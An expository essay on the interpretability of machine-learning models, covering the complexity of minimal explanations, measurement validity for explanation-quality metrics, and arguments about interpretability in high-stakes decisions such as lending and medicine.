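A single prediction can have exponentially many minimal reasons. With n yes-or-no features, the worst case grows like 2^n/√n. On the 19-question card, an applicant who answers yes to everything has 92,378. But a model has only one minimal global reason. It consists of every feature that, for at least one input, would change the output if changed alone. The other features never affect the output, so no minimal global reason can include them.

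For the lender, that one set contains all four facts. Even the home is included, because it decides the outcome for an applicant with a steady income and nothing else.

Bassan, Amir and Katz then asked how hard it is to compute whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists. A problem is easy in their sense if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for *NP-complete* or *coNP-complete* problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, as does a "no" answer to a coNP-complete problem.

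| Model | Smallest reason for one prediction | Smallest reason for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Easy |
| Neural network with ReLU units | Probably harder than either class | coNP-complete |

For one prediction of a linear model, an algorithm can rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision, then take them in that order until the remaining features cannot overturn it. For the lender's approved applicant, it would take income and then the payment record. To find the global set, the algorithm has to determine whether each feature is ever decisive. The home is worth 1 point and the threshold is 4, so the home is decisive only if the other features can add up to exactly 3, which a steady income does on its own.

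With hundreds of features and weights many digits long, this becomes the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. If the points are small whole numbers, as on the lender's card, the problem is easy again because a program can list every possible total.

The pattern is reversed for decision trees. An algorithm can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient for a whole tree by comparing the tree's leaves in pairs. It can then find the smallest sufficient set by trying to remove one feature at a time, in any order, because there is only one minimal set. For a single prediction, removing features one by one also produces a minimal set, but there may be a smaller one among exponentially many candidates.

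In a neural network, finding the global set takes about one verifier run per feature, though each run may be slow. Finding the shortest reason for one prediction can take exponentially many runs.

Bassan, Huang and Katz point out that the global set tends to include nearly every feature, because a feature that matters in a single rare case has to be in it. They therefore studied sets that only have to determine the decision with a chosen probability, averaged over all inputs. If all sixteen possible applicants are equally common, two who give the same answers about income, payments and savings get the same decision 94% of the time, so a 90% standard would leave out the home question. They proved that finding a minimal set of this kind is easy for a whole decision tree but NP-hard for one of its predictions.

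### What computing time shows about people

For a given type of explanation, Bassan, Amir and Katz count a model as more interpretable globally than locally if the global explanation is easier to compute. This definition is useful to someone writing software, but it is a poor measure of what people can understand. A computer can quickly find the global set for a tree with hundreds of thousands of tests, but that list of features would hardly help anyone predict the tree's outputs. The 19-question card is easy to understand, even though listing the minimal reasons for one approval would fill a book.

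Hardness results also describe how difficulty grows in the worst cases, which may be very unlike the models people use. Barceló and colleagues proved that several kinds of explanation for nearest-neighbour classifiers are NP-hard to find. Yet for classifiers that copy a single neighbour's label, they could compute explanations with standard solvers in under two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

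If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most researchers believe, the theorems rule out a general method that lets people quickly find the shortest reason for any decision a tree makes, because a computer could follow the same steps and solve the problem quickly. So a person who understands a large tree, in any ordinary sense of the word, may still be unable to give the shortest explanation of one decision. They can give a correct explanation by listing the tests along the path, but it may be much longer than necessary.

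### Understanding and proof

A person can derive a guarantee from their understanding of a model only if that understanding is exact and they can work out the guaranteed property from it. The lender's card meets both conditions. A large linear model can fail the second. Suppose one of its inputs is whether the applicant is over 60, and a regulator wants proof that this input never changes a decision. All the weights are visible, but Bassan, Amir and Katz showed that deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete in general. The regulator could avoid this problem by requiring that input's weight to be zero.

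Our understanding of a neural network is rarely exact. Gross and colleagues had a good account of how their small transformers pick the largest of four numbers, and they tried to prove the networks' accuracy with and without using that account.

| What the proof used | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Accuracy it guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the network | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
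| The division of the network into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the account of how each path works | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the networks made the proof about 70 million times shorter but weakened its guarantee by almost 30 percentage points. The networks were equally accurate in each case. The guarantee got weaker because the account left out small irregularities.

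The first row is also the clearest example of a guarantee without understanding. The proof that treated the network as a black box gave the strongest guarantee, and someone could check that proof without learning anything about attention or copying.

Some guarantees would bring understanding. Suppose a verifier proved that a network makes the same decision as the lender's two-part rule for every possible applicant. Anyone who read that specification would know how the network treats everybody, even without knowing what its units do. But the understanding would come from the rule, and the proof would only establish that the network follows it. Most specifications state only one limit on a model's behaviour and do not determine the rest of it.

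### Whether a guarantee is only stronger evidence

A serious objection to the threefold division is that it mixes coverage with certainty. Whole-model understanding and per-prediction explanations differ in how many cases they cover. A guarantee can cover many cases or a single decision, and it differs from the other two in how certain it is. It might therefore be better to drop guarantees as a separate property and assess any claim by how much it covers and how good the evidence for it is, which would give a two-by-two grid.

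| | Supported by tests | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| About the whole model | A simple tree gives the same output as the network in 90% of test cases | Nobody with a missed payment and no steady income gets a loan |
| About one prediction | LIME weights for one refusal | Income and a clean payment record were enough for this approval |

Some research already fits this grid. Bassan, Huang and Katz define local and global reasons, each in one version that always holds and another that holds with a chosen probability. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations found by other means.

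The objection is right about proof. A lender could support the claim about missed payments by checking thousands of past decisions instead of proving it, and the claim would be the same, with weaker evidence. But the grid puts different kinds of claim side by side. The claim about missed payments states what the model does, while the LIME weights are an attempt to explain why it did something. The black-box proof about the small transformers belongs in the top right-hand cell, although it explains nothing. The grid also leaves out the reader. Someone could prove an account of a whole model that nobody can follow, and whole-model understanding is something a person either has or lacks.

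It is better to keep the three requests and assess the strength of the evidence for each separately. A formal guarantee is the strongest possible answer to someone who wants to be sure a model will never do something, and a proved sufficient reason is an equally strong answer to someone who asks about one decision. Proof can also establish that an account of the whole model is true, but only a test on people can show that they understand it.

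Scope is also a matter of degree, so two rows are too few. For example, the proof that income and a clean payment record were enough for one approval covers four possible applicants. Erasmus and colleagues handle this better by calling one explanation local relative to another if the cases it explains are a subset of those the other explains.

### Other ways to divide the subject

Erasmus and colleagues argue that even a very complex network can be explained in the philosophy-of-science sense, for example by deducing its output from its function and input. Complexity makes this explanation harder to understand, but it remains an explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

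"What Is Interpretability?" classifies interpretations in three ways. An interpretation can be local or global. It is total if it changes every part of the original explanation and partial if it leaves some part unchanged, such as the output to be explained. It can also either approximate the original or have the same structure in more familiar terms. LIME is local and approximate. The last distinction is valuable because it requires people to admit when an explanation is only roughly true, which the distinction between local and global does not. The scheme has no separate category for limits on what a model may do, since such limits do not make anything easier to understand.

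Roscher and colleagues distinguish three levels by what an answer draws on. Transparency concerns the machine-learning method, interpretability concerns the trained model together with data, and explainability also requires a person who knows the subject and has a question in mind. A heatmap for one image is therefore an interpretation, and even a large collection of heatmaps becomes an explanation only when someone connects them to that question. For example, the same few variables might matter in every case, while the important discovery is that their order of importance changes from case to case. This scheme suits scientists who use a model to learn about the world, but a refused loan applicant mostly wants to know what the model did and may not need a theory of why people default.

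Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose a single definition instead. They think the field has produced long lists of desirable properties because it lacks a formal one. In their definition, a model is interpretable for a particular user if it meets four conditions:

- The user can correctly predict its outputs.
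- It keeps only the information in the input that the task requires.
- Its variables mean the same to the model as to the user.
- Its form, such as a weighted sum, is one that the user can reason about.

They call these conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a change. The first requires that a user who sees an input translated into their own terms predict the same result as running the model and translating its output. They regard this condition as necessary but not sufficient, which fits the finding that some people predict a model well while describing the wrong rule. Checking the condition case by case is also impossible, because there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of even ten by ten pixels. The second condition is meant to make the check manageable.

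The fourth condition makes the verdict depend on the reader. In the paper's example, a model usually outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot predict the model's output, but a researcher who knows more kinds of function can. The definition is also strict enough to exclude feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, and decision trees that work on single pixels.

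This definition of whole-model understanding is more precise than most, but it does not replace the other two properties. The lender's card could meet all four conditions for a loan officer and still approve people without a steady income, so a regulator who wants to forbid that needs a separate requirement. A refused applicant who gets an accurate counterfactual from an opaque network learns something useful, even though the network does not meet the definition.

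A model can also meet one of the four conditions without meeting another. Barbiero and colleagues observe that some models use concepts people recognise but combine them through an arbitrary neural network, which meets the third condition and fails the fourth. They allow that future research may add further conditions. Even if the word "interpretable" is reserved for models that meet every condition, a developer whose model fails still needs to know which condition it failed.

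## Whether the three properties can be scored separately

Two properties can be distinct even if nobody can measure them separately. Suppose a bank asks its loan officers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they understand a lending model and how good its explanations are. Officers who like the software may answer 5 to both questions, and officers who find it slow may answer 2 to both. Both ratings would then measure only how much the officers like the software.

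Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades because they try to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is named after. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity. Borsboom requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Messick and Kane ask whether the conclusions people draw from a score are justified. For Cronbach and Meehl (1955), a property gets its meaning from a theory of how it relates to other properties, and a test is valid if its scores show the relations that the theory predicts.

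For testing language models, Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, partly because it doesn't require settling whether a model really has a property called reasoning. The account is also useful for interpretability because it allows scores for distinct properties to be related. Someone who understands the lender's card can work out an explanation for any applicant, so across small models like this one, scores for understanding and explanation should be correlated. But when engineers have verified a network without reading it, the guarantee should not be a sign that anyone understands the network.

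The other two accounts help catch different faults. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people predicted a classifier's outputs well but described the wrong rule, so their scores must have come from something other than understanding the rule. A regulator who learns that a bank's explanations are 80% faithful on average may conclude that one applicant's explanation is right, though the average does not justify that conclusion.

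### How to check a measure

*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result across repeated uses, samples of the data, or raters. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Counting the letters in an explanation gives the same answer every time, but the count is a poor measure of whether the explanation is true.

*Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same property agree. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures meant for different properties do not all track the same thing. Both are assessed with correlations, which range from −1 to 1. Several of the studies below use Kendall's τ, a correlation that compares two rankings pair by pair. For example, 12 explanation methods form 66 pairs. If two measures rank 63 of those pairs in the same order and 3 in the opposite order, τ is (63 − 3)/66, or about 0.91.

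In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both kinds of validity with a single table, in which researchers measure several properties by several methods. Suppose the bank scores many lending models for understanding and for explanation, and uses a practical test and a questionnaire for each. With invented numbers, a good result would look like this:

| | Understanding, test | Understanding, questionnaire | Explanation, test | Explanation, questionnaire |
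|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, test | 0.9 | | | |
| Understanding, questionnaire | 0.6 | 0.9 | | |
| Explanation, test | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Explanation, questionnaire | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The diagonal shows the reliability of each measure. The test and the questionnaire for the same property largely agree, with a correlation of 0.6 for each property, which is evidence of convergent validity. The remaining correlations are low, which is evidence of discriminant validity. The highest of them, 0.3, is between the two questionnaires, perhaps because the same officers filled in both. If it were 0.8, the questionnaires would correlate more strongly with each other than with the tests of the properties they ask about, and the bank would have to conclude that they mostly measure something other than those properties.

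Researchers can learn from low correlations between properties only if different measures of the same property agree with each other. A measure that produced random numbers would also have low correlations with every other measure, so it would seem to capture a separate property even though it captured nothing.

### Whether measures of faithfulness agree

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) looked for such agreement among 14 measures of explanations for image classifiers. Six measure faithfulness, three stability and three brevity. The other two check whether an explanation changes after scrambling the model or asking about a different label. The team applied the measures to nine real explanation methods and three dummies, using 2,000 pictures from each of two collections. The dummies were random dots, an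 edge-detecting filter, and the same central blob for every image.

Some pairs of measures agreed so closely that a researcher could drop one of the two. Two measures of brevity ranked the twelve methods almost identically, with τ between 0.94 and 1, and two measures of stability had τ between 0.88 and 1. But no pair of faithfulness measures correlated significantly across all the models and collections. The most consistent pair had τ of 0.82 and 0.73 for two classifiers on one collection, and no significant correlation on the other collection.

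The faithfulness results also depended on how the tester filled in deleted pixels. With white pixels, one pair of measures had a correlation of −0.67, so they tended to rank the methods in opposite orders. With another type of filling, the correlation was −0.01. Only one of the six measures ranked the methods similarly with every filling. None consistently ranked the three dummies last, and one ranked the blob best or worst depending on the pictures.

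Measures from different families did not correlate significantly either. Stassin and colleagues consider this consistent with the view that each family measures a different property. That view is reasonable for stability and brevity, where some measures within the family agree. It is too generous for faithfulness, because measures that disagree with one another can hardly show that faithfulness is a distinct property. With only twelve methods and so many pairs to test, a correlation between families also had to reach roughly 0.7 to count as significant, so the study could have missed moderate correlations.

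In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found much more agreement. They applied 17 measures to 13 explanation methods, using eight datasets and four models that read documents such as letters, forms and receipts. Five faithfulness measures correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated with those five at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two more, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of them, and the team calls both unreliable. Three brevity measures correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.66, while a fourth correlated with them weakly or not at all.

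The two studies differ in many ways, so it is uncertain why one found agreement and the other did not. One likely reason is the replacement values. Saifullah and colleagues tested how different replacements affected each model's performance before choosing, to avoid inputs unlike the training data. But some of the agreement may come from shared methods, because three of the five measures that correlated strongly work by changing features in order of their credit and watching the output. Those three would tend to agree even if this procedure were a poor test of faithfulness.

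How closely two measures agree can also depend on how researchers pool the results. Selbæk and Hammer compared infidelity with their own test, which reconstructs a model's outputs from its explanations. The correlation was 0.12 when they pooled all their datasets and models, but 0.43 when they ranked four explanation methods for one model on one dataset, which is the comparison a developer has to make when choosing a method.

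Their experiment with damaged explanations shows why correlations are not enough. A common faithfulness measure ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one 98% of the time, compared with 97% for their own test and 96% for a stability measure. Yet the stability measure's rankings of the four methods hardly correlated with those of their test (0.04). Adding noise to an explanation probably makes it vary more when the input changes, so a stability measure detects this kind of damage. It would not detect an explanation that is wrong in the same way in every case.

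### Truth and readability

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) make the fullest use of Campbell and Fiske's table, in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They studied concepts in small language models, where a concept is a pattern of internal activity that may correspond to an idea. One concept was active on words such as "north", "west" and "southern". For the main analysis, they used two methods of finding concepts and took 100 from each.

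A concept's faithfulness was measured by how much the output changed when the concept was strengthened or removed inside the network. Its readability was measured by whether the words most closely connected with it had similar meanings. Three people also rated the concepts from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed well, with τ between 0.73 and 0.79 on average, and the best automatic measure of readability for input words correlated with them at 0.56.

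Li and colleagues required a reliability of 0.9, a common minimum in psychology, and discarded four measures that fell short. One of the four used a language model to describe each concept and then predict from the description when it would be active. Repeating the procedure gave noticeably different scores, which is a reason for caution about replacing human participants with language models.

The remaining measures of faithfulness correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average and with the measures of readability at 0.0 to 0.3, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for. Readability itself turned out to cover both the words that activate a concept and the words the concept makes the model more likely to produce. The first can be easy to interpret when the second are not, and measures of the two correlated at less than 0.15.

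An important weakness in the evidence is that all the faithfulness measures involve interfering with the network, while all the automatic readability measures involve comparing words. The two groups might therefore differ partly because the procedures differ. To tell whether the properties themselves differ, researchers would have to measure both in the same way, for example by asking people to describe a concept and to predict the effect of removing it.

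These concepts apply across many inputs, so the result is more relevant to whole-model understanding than to explaining one output. If the truth and readability of an account vary as independently as Li and colleagues found, even whole-model understanding may need more than one score.

### What people's ratings measure

Many studies use questionnaires, which are cheap, to have people rate several qualities of an explanation. A *factor analysis* can show whether these ratings measure different things. It models the correlations among the ratings as the result of a smaller number of hidden quantities, called factors. Ratings that belong to the same factor rise and fall together.

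Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tried this with systems that answer a question and point to the sentences that support the answer. Each of 75 people judged 25 answers from one system. There were 15 systems, of which the team had made five artificially by combining correct or random answers with correct, random or excessive evidence. The analysis produced four factors:

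- The correctness of the answer, including people's ratings of it.
- The overlap between the system's evidence and sentences that human annotators had picked.
- The length of the evidence.
- A mixture of three automatic scores and all the human ratings of the explanation.

The mixture included ratings of whether the explanation helped people judge the answer, whether it showed how the system had reached the answer, and how usable the system was. People can tell these questions apart, but their ratings did not form separate factors. The result is fragile because the analysis sorted 20 scores using data from only 15 systems. Only four of the 14 procedures for choosing the number of factors favoured four, although no other number had more support.

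A larger dataset gave a clearer separation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations by 196 people, after excluding ten others for careless answers or similar reasons. Three factors accounted for 65.9% of the variation in seven rated qualities. Trust, feasibility, consistency, fairness and completeness belonged mainly to the largest factor. The second factor was almost entirely understandability, which had a correlation of 0.92 with it. The third factor was weaker and drew mostly on completeness and complexity.

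The question about understanding measured whether people had understood the phrasing of the explanation, and the researchers included it mainly to detect poor English. Its results therefore don't show that people's understanding of a model is separate from their other judgements. Complexity also looks more independent than it probably is. People rated it from −2 ("too simple") to +2 ("too complex"), and the most satisfied people chose answers near 0. An ordinary correlation measures a steady rise or fall, so it can miss a dislike of both extremes.

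In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) found almost no separation. They showed 166 people two explanations of why software had flagged an online review as fake or accepted it as genuine. One highlighted words in the review, and the other gave reasons in ordinary sentences. People compared the two on six scales, and the questions within each scale agreed with one another. But satisfaction correlated with understandability at about 0.99, and trust correlated with support for decisions at 0.96. Psychologists usually start to doubt that two scales measure different things when their correlation passes 0.85 or 0.90. Only mental effort was clearly different, correlating with the other five scales at 0.21 to 0.35.

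Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap to a halo effect, in which a general impression shapes the answer to every question. Their design probably strengthened this effect, because participants always compared the same two formats, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. Somebody who preferred the sentences could therefore express that preference on all six scales. The team still analysed the scales separately because the concepts differ in theory, but called any differences between them provisional.

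Better questionnaires might reduce the halo effect, but they would still record opinions. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Schuff and colleagues, people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and more trustworthy but performed better with the other. A bank that wants to know whether its officers understand a model should therefore ask them to predict what the model will do.

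### What a test of all three would need

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the qualities of per-prediction explanations, such as whether they are faithful, stable, short or well liked. Finding that these qualities are perfectly distinct, or all the same, would not show whether explanation is distinct from whole-model understanding or from a formal guarantee. None of the studies discussed here scores all three properties on the same models.

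Each property can be scored without scoring the others. A verifier needs no human participants and no explanation. A test of forward simulation needs people and a way of presenting the model, but no proof. A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful without knowing whether anybody understands it. The procedures are therefore separate, but their results might still be correlated.

Researchers could find out by measuring each property, in at least two ways where possible, on several dozen models that are small enough to verify. They could measure understanding with forward and counterfactual simulation from memory, and explanations with a deletion test and a reconstruction test like Selbæk and Hammer's. For guarantees, they could list required properties in advance and count how many a verifier can prove.

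The correlation between the three scores would depend heavily on which models are tested. In a group that ranged from the lender's card to large networks, the small models would probably score well on all three properties and the large ones badly. The scores would then correlate because model size affects all of them, just as shoe size and reading ability correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. A fair test would have to compare models of similar size and type, or adjust for those differences. Among networks of equal size, the correlations might almost disappear.

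### Three scales that differ in kind

Even if the three properties turned out to be distinct, their scores would not be amounts of the same thing.

| Property | A typical score | What could change it while the model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-model understanding | Share of outputs that people predict correctly | Testing different people, or hiding the explanation before they answer |
| Per-prediction explanation | How closely the explanations match the model | Choosing a different replacement for deleted features |
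| Formal guarantee | Proved, disproved or undecided | Using a better verifier |

A success rate has to be compared with guessing. If half of all applicants get a loan, somebody who knows nothing about the model can predict 50% of the decisions, so a score of 60% is only ten points better than guessing. In Selbæk and Hammer's test, a faithfulness score of 1 means that the explanations reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, and 0 means that they do no better than predicting the average output every time. Shuffled SHAP explanations scored −0.42, worse than that baseline. Because the two scales measure different things, an increase of ten percentage points in the success rate is not equivalent to an increase of 0.1 in faithfulness.

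Proof does not come in degrees, so a verifier that has checked 99% of the possible cases provides a complete guarantee for those cases and none for the rest, which may include the applicant the regulator is worried about. Two measures of faithfulness can disagree without either being faulty, but if one verifier proves a property and another finds a counterexample to it, one of them has made a mistake.

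People can grade guarantees only by coverage, meaning how many inputs or how many required properties the proofs cover. On the lender's card, the guarantee about missed payments covers four of the sixteen possible applicants. It is also true that nobody scores more than 8 points, but that guarantee covers all sixteen and protects no one. So coverage is worth reporting only for properties that somebody needs. If inputs can take any value, as incomes can, the share covered also depends on whether one counts possible incomes or actual applicants.

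Coverage depends on the tool as well as the model. In the 2026 verification competition, one verifier reported proving properties of vision transformers that the winner could not settle for the same networks. A property left undecided may well hold, and a later tool may prove it, so an undecided result is not a low score for the network.

### One total or a profile

A buyer comparing lending models may want one number. A *composite* score combines the results, usually as a weighted average, while a *profile* gives each property its own score and does not add them up. Suppose a regulator has two requirements for a lender: to approve nobody who has missed a payment and lacks a steady income, and to approve nobody at all without a steady income. With invented figures, the lender's card and a neural network might compare like this:

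| | Outputs that loan officers predict correctly | Faithfulness of explanations | Required properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's card | 95% | 100% | 1 of 2 |
| Neural network | 55% | 80% | 2 of 2 |

If each column counts equally, the card wins by 82 to 78. If guarantees count double, the network wins by 84 to 74. If the columns count equally but the first is rescaled so that guessing (50%) scores 0, 95% becomes 90, 55% becomes 10, and the card wins by 80 to 63. Facts about the models don't determine which of these methods to use. The regulator could not accept the card at any score because it approves some people without a steady income, which the profile shows at once.

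Composites are sometimes justified. In the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben describes, reasoning is a weighted composite of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and psychologists can defend this composite with evidence about how abilities correlate. Similarly, a developer could average several faithfulness measures that agree, to reduce the effect of any one measure's quirks. Including infidelity in that average would make no sense if it correlates with none of the others. A composite can also combine unrelated things if there is an agreed basis for the weights, as when statisticians weight prices by what households spend. There is no such basis for weighting an officer's understanding against a proof.

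A single score also gives people a reason to work towards the score itself. Schuff and colleagues compared the score used to rank systems on a public leaderboard with people's ratings of those systems. The correlations fell over time, from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They had ratings for only ten of the submitted systems, so the trend is suggestive at best. With a profile, developers could still work towards the scores, but they would find it harder to hide a loss on one property behind a gain on another.

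*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, comes close to a profile. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor first rates each dimension's need for protection in the given application as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause. Dimensions rated low need no further examination, although reliability can never be rated low.

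The catalogue's example of a high rating for transparency is a medical diagnosis system whose decisions nobody can trace. A system that answers customers' questions about credit gets a medium rating. Face recognition at a door gets a low one, because a guard checking a mistake looks at the person's face and gains nothing from a list of facial features.

For every dimension with a medium or high rating, the assessor sets criteria suited to the application, collects evidence and records any gaps. Poretschkin and colleagues avoid universal numerical thresholds because a threshold that suits one application may be too strict or too lax for another. Finally, the assessor makes a reasoned judgement across the dimensions, which must account for conflicts between them. For example, more transparency may give attackers useful information.

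The catalogue gives transparency a single rating, so it does not rate whole-model understanding and per-prediction explanation separately. It distinguishes them only in its criteria. One suggested criterion is that a significant share of test participants confirm that they find the account of how the application works clear. Another is that a significant share confirm the same about the account of how individual outputs arise. The participants should have about the same qualifications as the people who will use the system or be affected by its decisions. Such opinions overlap strongly in Naveed and colleagues' study, so an assessor who relies on them could easily record the same impression twice.

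The catalogue places robustness under reliability, so a formal guarantee, such as a proof that small changes to an image cannot alter its label, would be evidence of reliability. A bank could therefore be rated low for transparency and high for reliability, and would then need strong evidence that its model behaves well but would not have to explain it. But transparency has only one rating, so if refused applicants need good explanations and nobody needs to understand the whole model, the rating is high for both, and the assessor has to separate the two needs later, when setting the criteria.

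## Whether higher stakes call for more interpretability

Assessors who use the Fraunhofer catalogue ask for more transparency where a failure would do more damage. An argument for this link has to explain why a serious risk calls for understanding or explanation in particular. Many people find the link obvious, since a patient has more to lose from a wrong diagnosis than a shopper has from a bad recommendation. But someone worried about harmful errors could also test the model more thoroughly, prove limits on what it does, or give it a smaller part in the decision.

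### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that people have not fully specified what they want from a system. A bank may want its lending model to be fair, but nobody can list every form that unfairness might take. No test can check a requirement that nobody has stated, but a person who sees the model's reasoning may notice that something is wrong with it.

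Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify their uncertainty about a missile's location and include it in their calculations, but they can't do this for a kind of discrimination that nobody has thought of.

On this account, high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation, so Doshi-Velez and Kim can exempt well-tested systems such as aircraft collision avoidance. One objection is that nobody can be sure a specification is complete, however good the system's record. They could reply that real use also tests unstated requirements, because accidents and complaints reveal them. This reply is stronger for sorting post, where misdirected letters come back, than for lending, where the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

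The reply may also explain why stakes matter. Waiting for failures is a reasonable way to find gaps in a specification when failures do little harm, but not when each one may kill somebody. People then have a reason to look for gaps by examining the model before they use it. But once they can state the missing requirement precisely, a formal guarantee deals with it better than an explanation does.

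### Choosing a readable model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws a stronger conclusion: for serious decisions, people should use models that are interpretable in themselves instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Post-hoc explanations can misrepresent the model.
2. People who rely on a wrong explanation of a serious decision can do great harm.
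3. A readable model can usually do the job about as well.

Post-hoc explanations may still be useful even if they misrepresent the model. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) compares them with idealised scientific models such as the ideal gas law, which isn't strictly true of any real gas but helps people understand how gases behave. Holm adds that explanation methods still have to meet the standard of validated scientific models. Doctors seldom know when a heatmap is unreliable, whereas physicists know roughly when the gas law fails.

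There is some evidence that readable models can compete on accuracy. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. These studies don't establish that a readable alternative exists for every task. One is probably hardest to find for images and text, where single inputs such as pixels mean little to a reader.

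Rudin proposed a strict rule, reported in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Hardly anyone could supply such a proof, since nobody can search every possible model, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* expects that the rule would rarely, if ever, allow a black box. A milder rule would require developers to show that they had seriously tried to build an interpretable model with similar accuracy. Even this would change current practice, if *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is right that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. That paper attributes the field's habits partly to its origins in low-stakes tasks, such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements.

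Somebody also has to decide what counts as similar accuracy. If a readable model misses twelve cancers in every thousand patients and an opaque one misses ten, the hospital has to weigh the two additional missed cancers against the benefits of a readable model. Those benefits depend on whether the staff can use what they read, and seeing the eight-fact apartment formula did not help people predict that model's output.

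### Costlier errors and stronger evidence

Philosophers of science use the term *inductive risk* for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. If a mistake would have serious consequences, people should want more evidence before accepting the hypothesis. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies this idea to models that researchers use to explain something about the world.

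Sullivan compares two image classifiers that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers took its success as support for a theory of how sexual orientation originates. Wrongly accepting that theory could do great harm, because people have used claims about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people still experience discrimination in much of the world.

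Sullivan concludes that higher stakes call for more independent evidence that the patterns in the model hold in the world. Doctors already have this evidence for melanoma, since they judge moles by their appearance, but the link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan concludes that higher stakes also call for a more reliable account of which patterns the model uses. Heatmaps suggested that the orientation classifier relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, which would undermine its value as evidence about facial structure.

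Even if the risk of serious errors calls for more evidence, a critic could ask why that evidence has to come from inside the model. Researchers could have tested the effect of grooming by photographing the same people with different hair and make-up. But they would first have had to suspect that grooming mattered, and an explanation can prompt that suspicion. Heatmaps are therefore useful as a source of hypotheses. They are less convincing as proof, since Clark and colleagues found that attribution methods highlighted a watermark whether or not the model had learned to use it as a clue.

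Sullivan's conclusion is about when a model can explain something, and Sullivan leaves open whether some high-stakes uses need less transparency. So the conclusion doesn't imply that a hospital has to understand its melanoma detector before using it. Sullivan also notes that the melanoma model is accurate only on white skin, which a hospital could discover by testing the model on patients with other skin colors.

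### What a doctor can know

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. Suppose that the system is reliable and the prediction is true. They argue that the doctor still doesn't know it, roughly as follows:

1. A person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false.
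2. The system may be malfunctioning, and the doctor has no way to check its output.
3. With so much at stake for the patient, the doctor can't dismiss that possibility.
4. From the doctor's perspective, then, the belief could easily be false, and it is a matter of luck if it is true.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), whose view Buijsman discusses, think doctors are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them. They judge reliability by expert knowledge as well as test scores. A system for detecting criminality from faces would fail their standard however well it scored, because experts have no reason to think faces indicate criminality. A defender of this view could add that doctors often have to act on good evidence without knowledge in the strict sense.

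Schmidt and colleagues could answer that a reliable system is right in most cases, but the patient wants to know whether this case is an exception. That is a fair point, but an explanation helps only if it lets the doctor recognise the exception, and a second, independent test might do that just as well. The argument therefore supports making outputs checkable, and an explanation is one way to do that.

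### What people are owed

The arguments so far treat interpretability as a way to avoid errors, but Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them to advocate for themselves. As Buijsman describes this view, people have to understand a system of rules well enough to pursue their own goals within it and to hold somebody to account when it treats them wrongly. A refused applicant who learns that a missed payment was decisive can correct the record if it is wrong. Being able to do so matters more when the decision is more important, and it still matters when the model is accurate.

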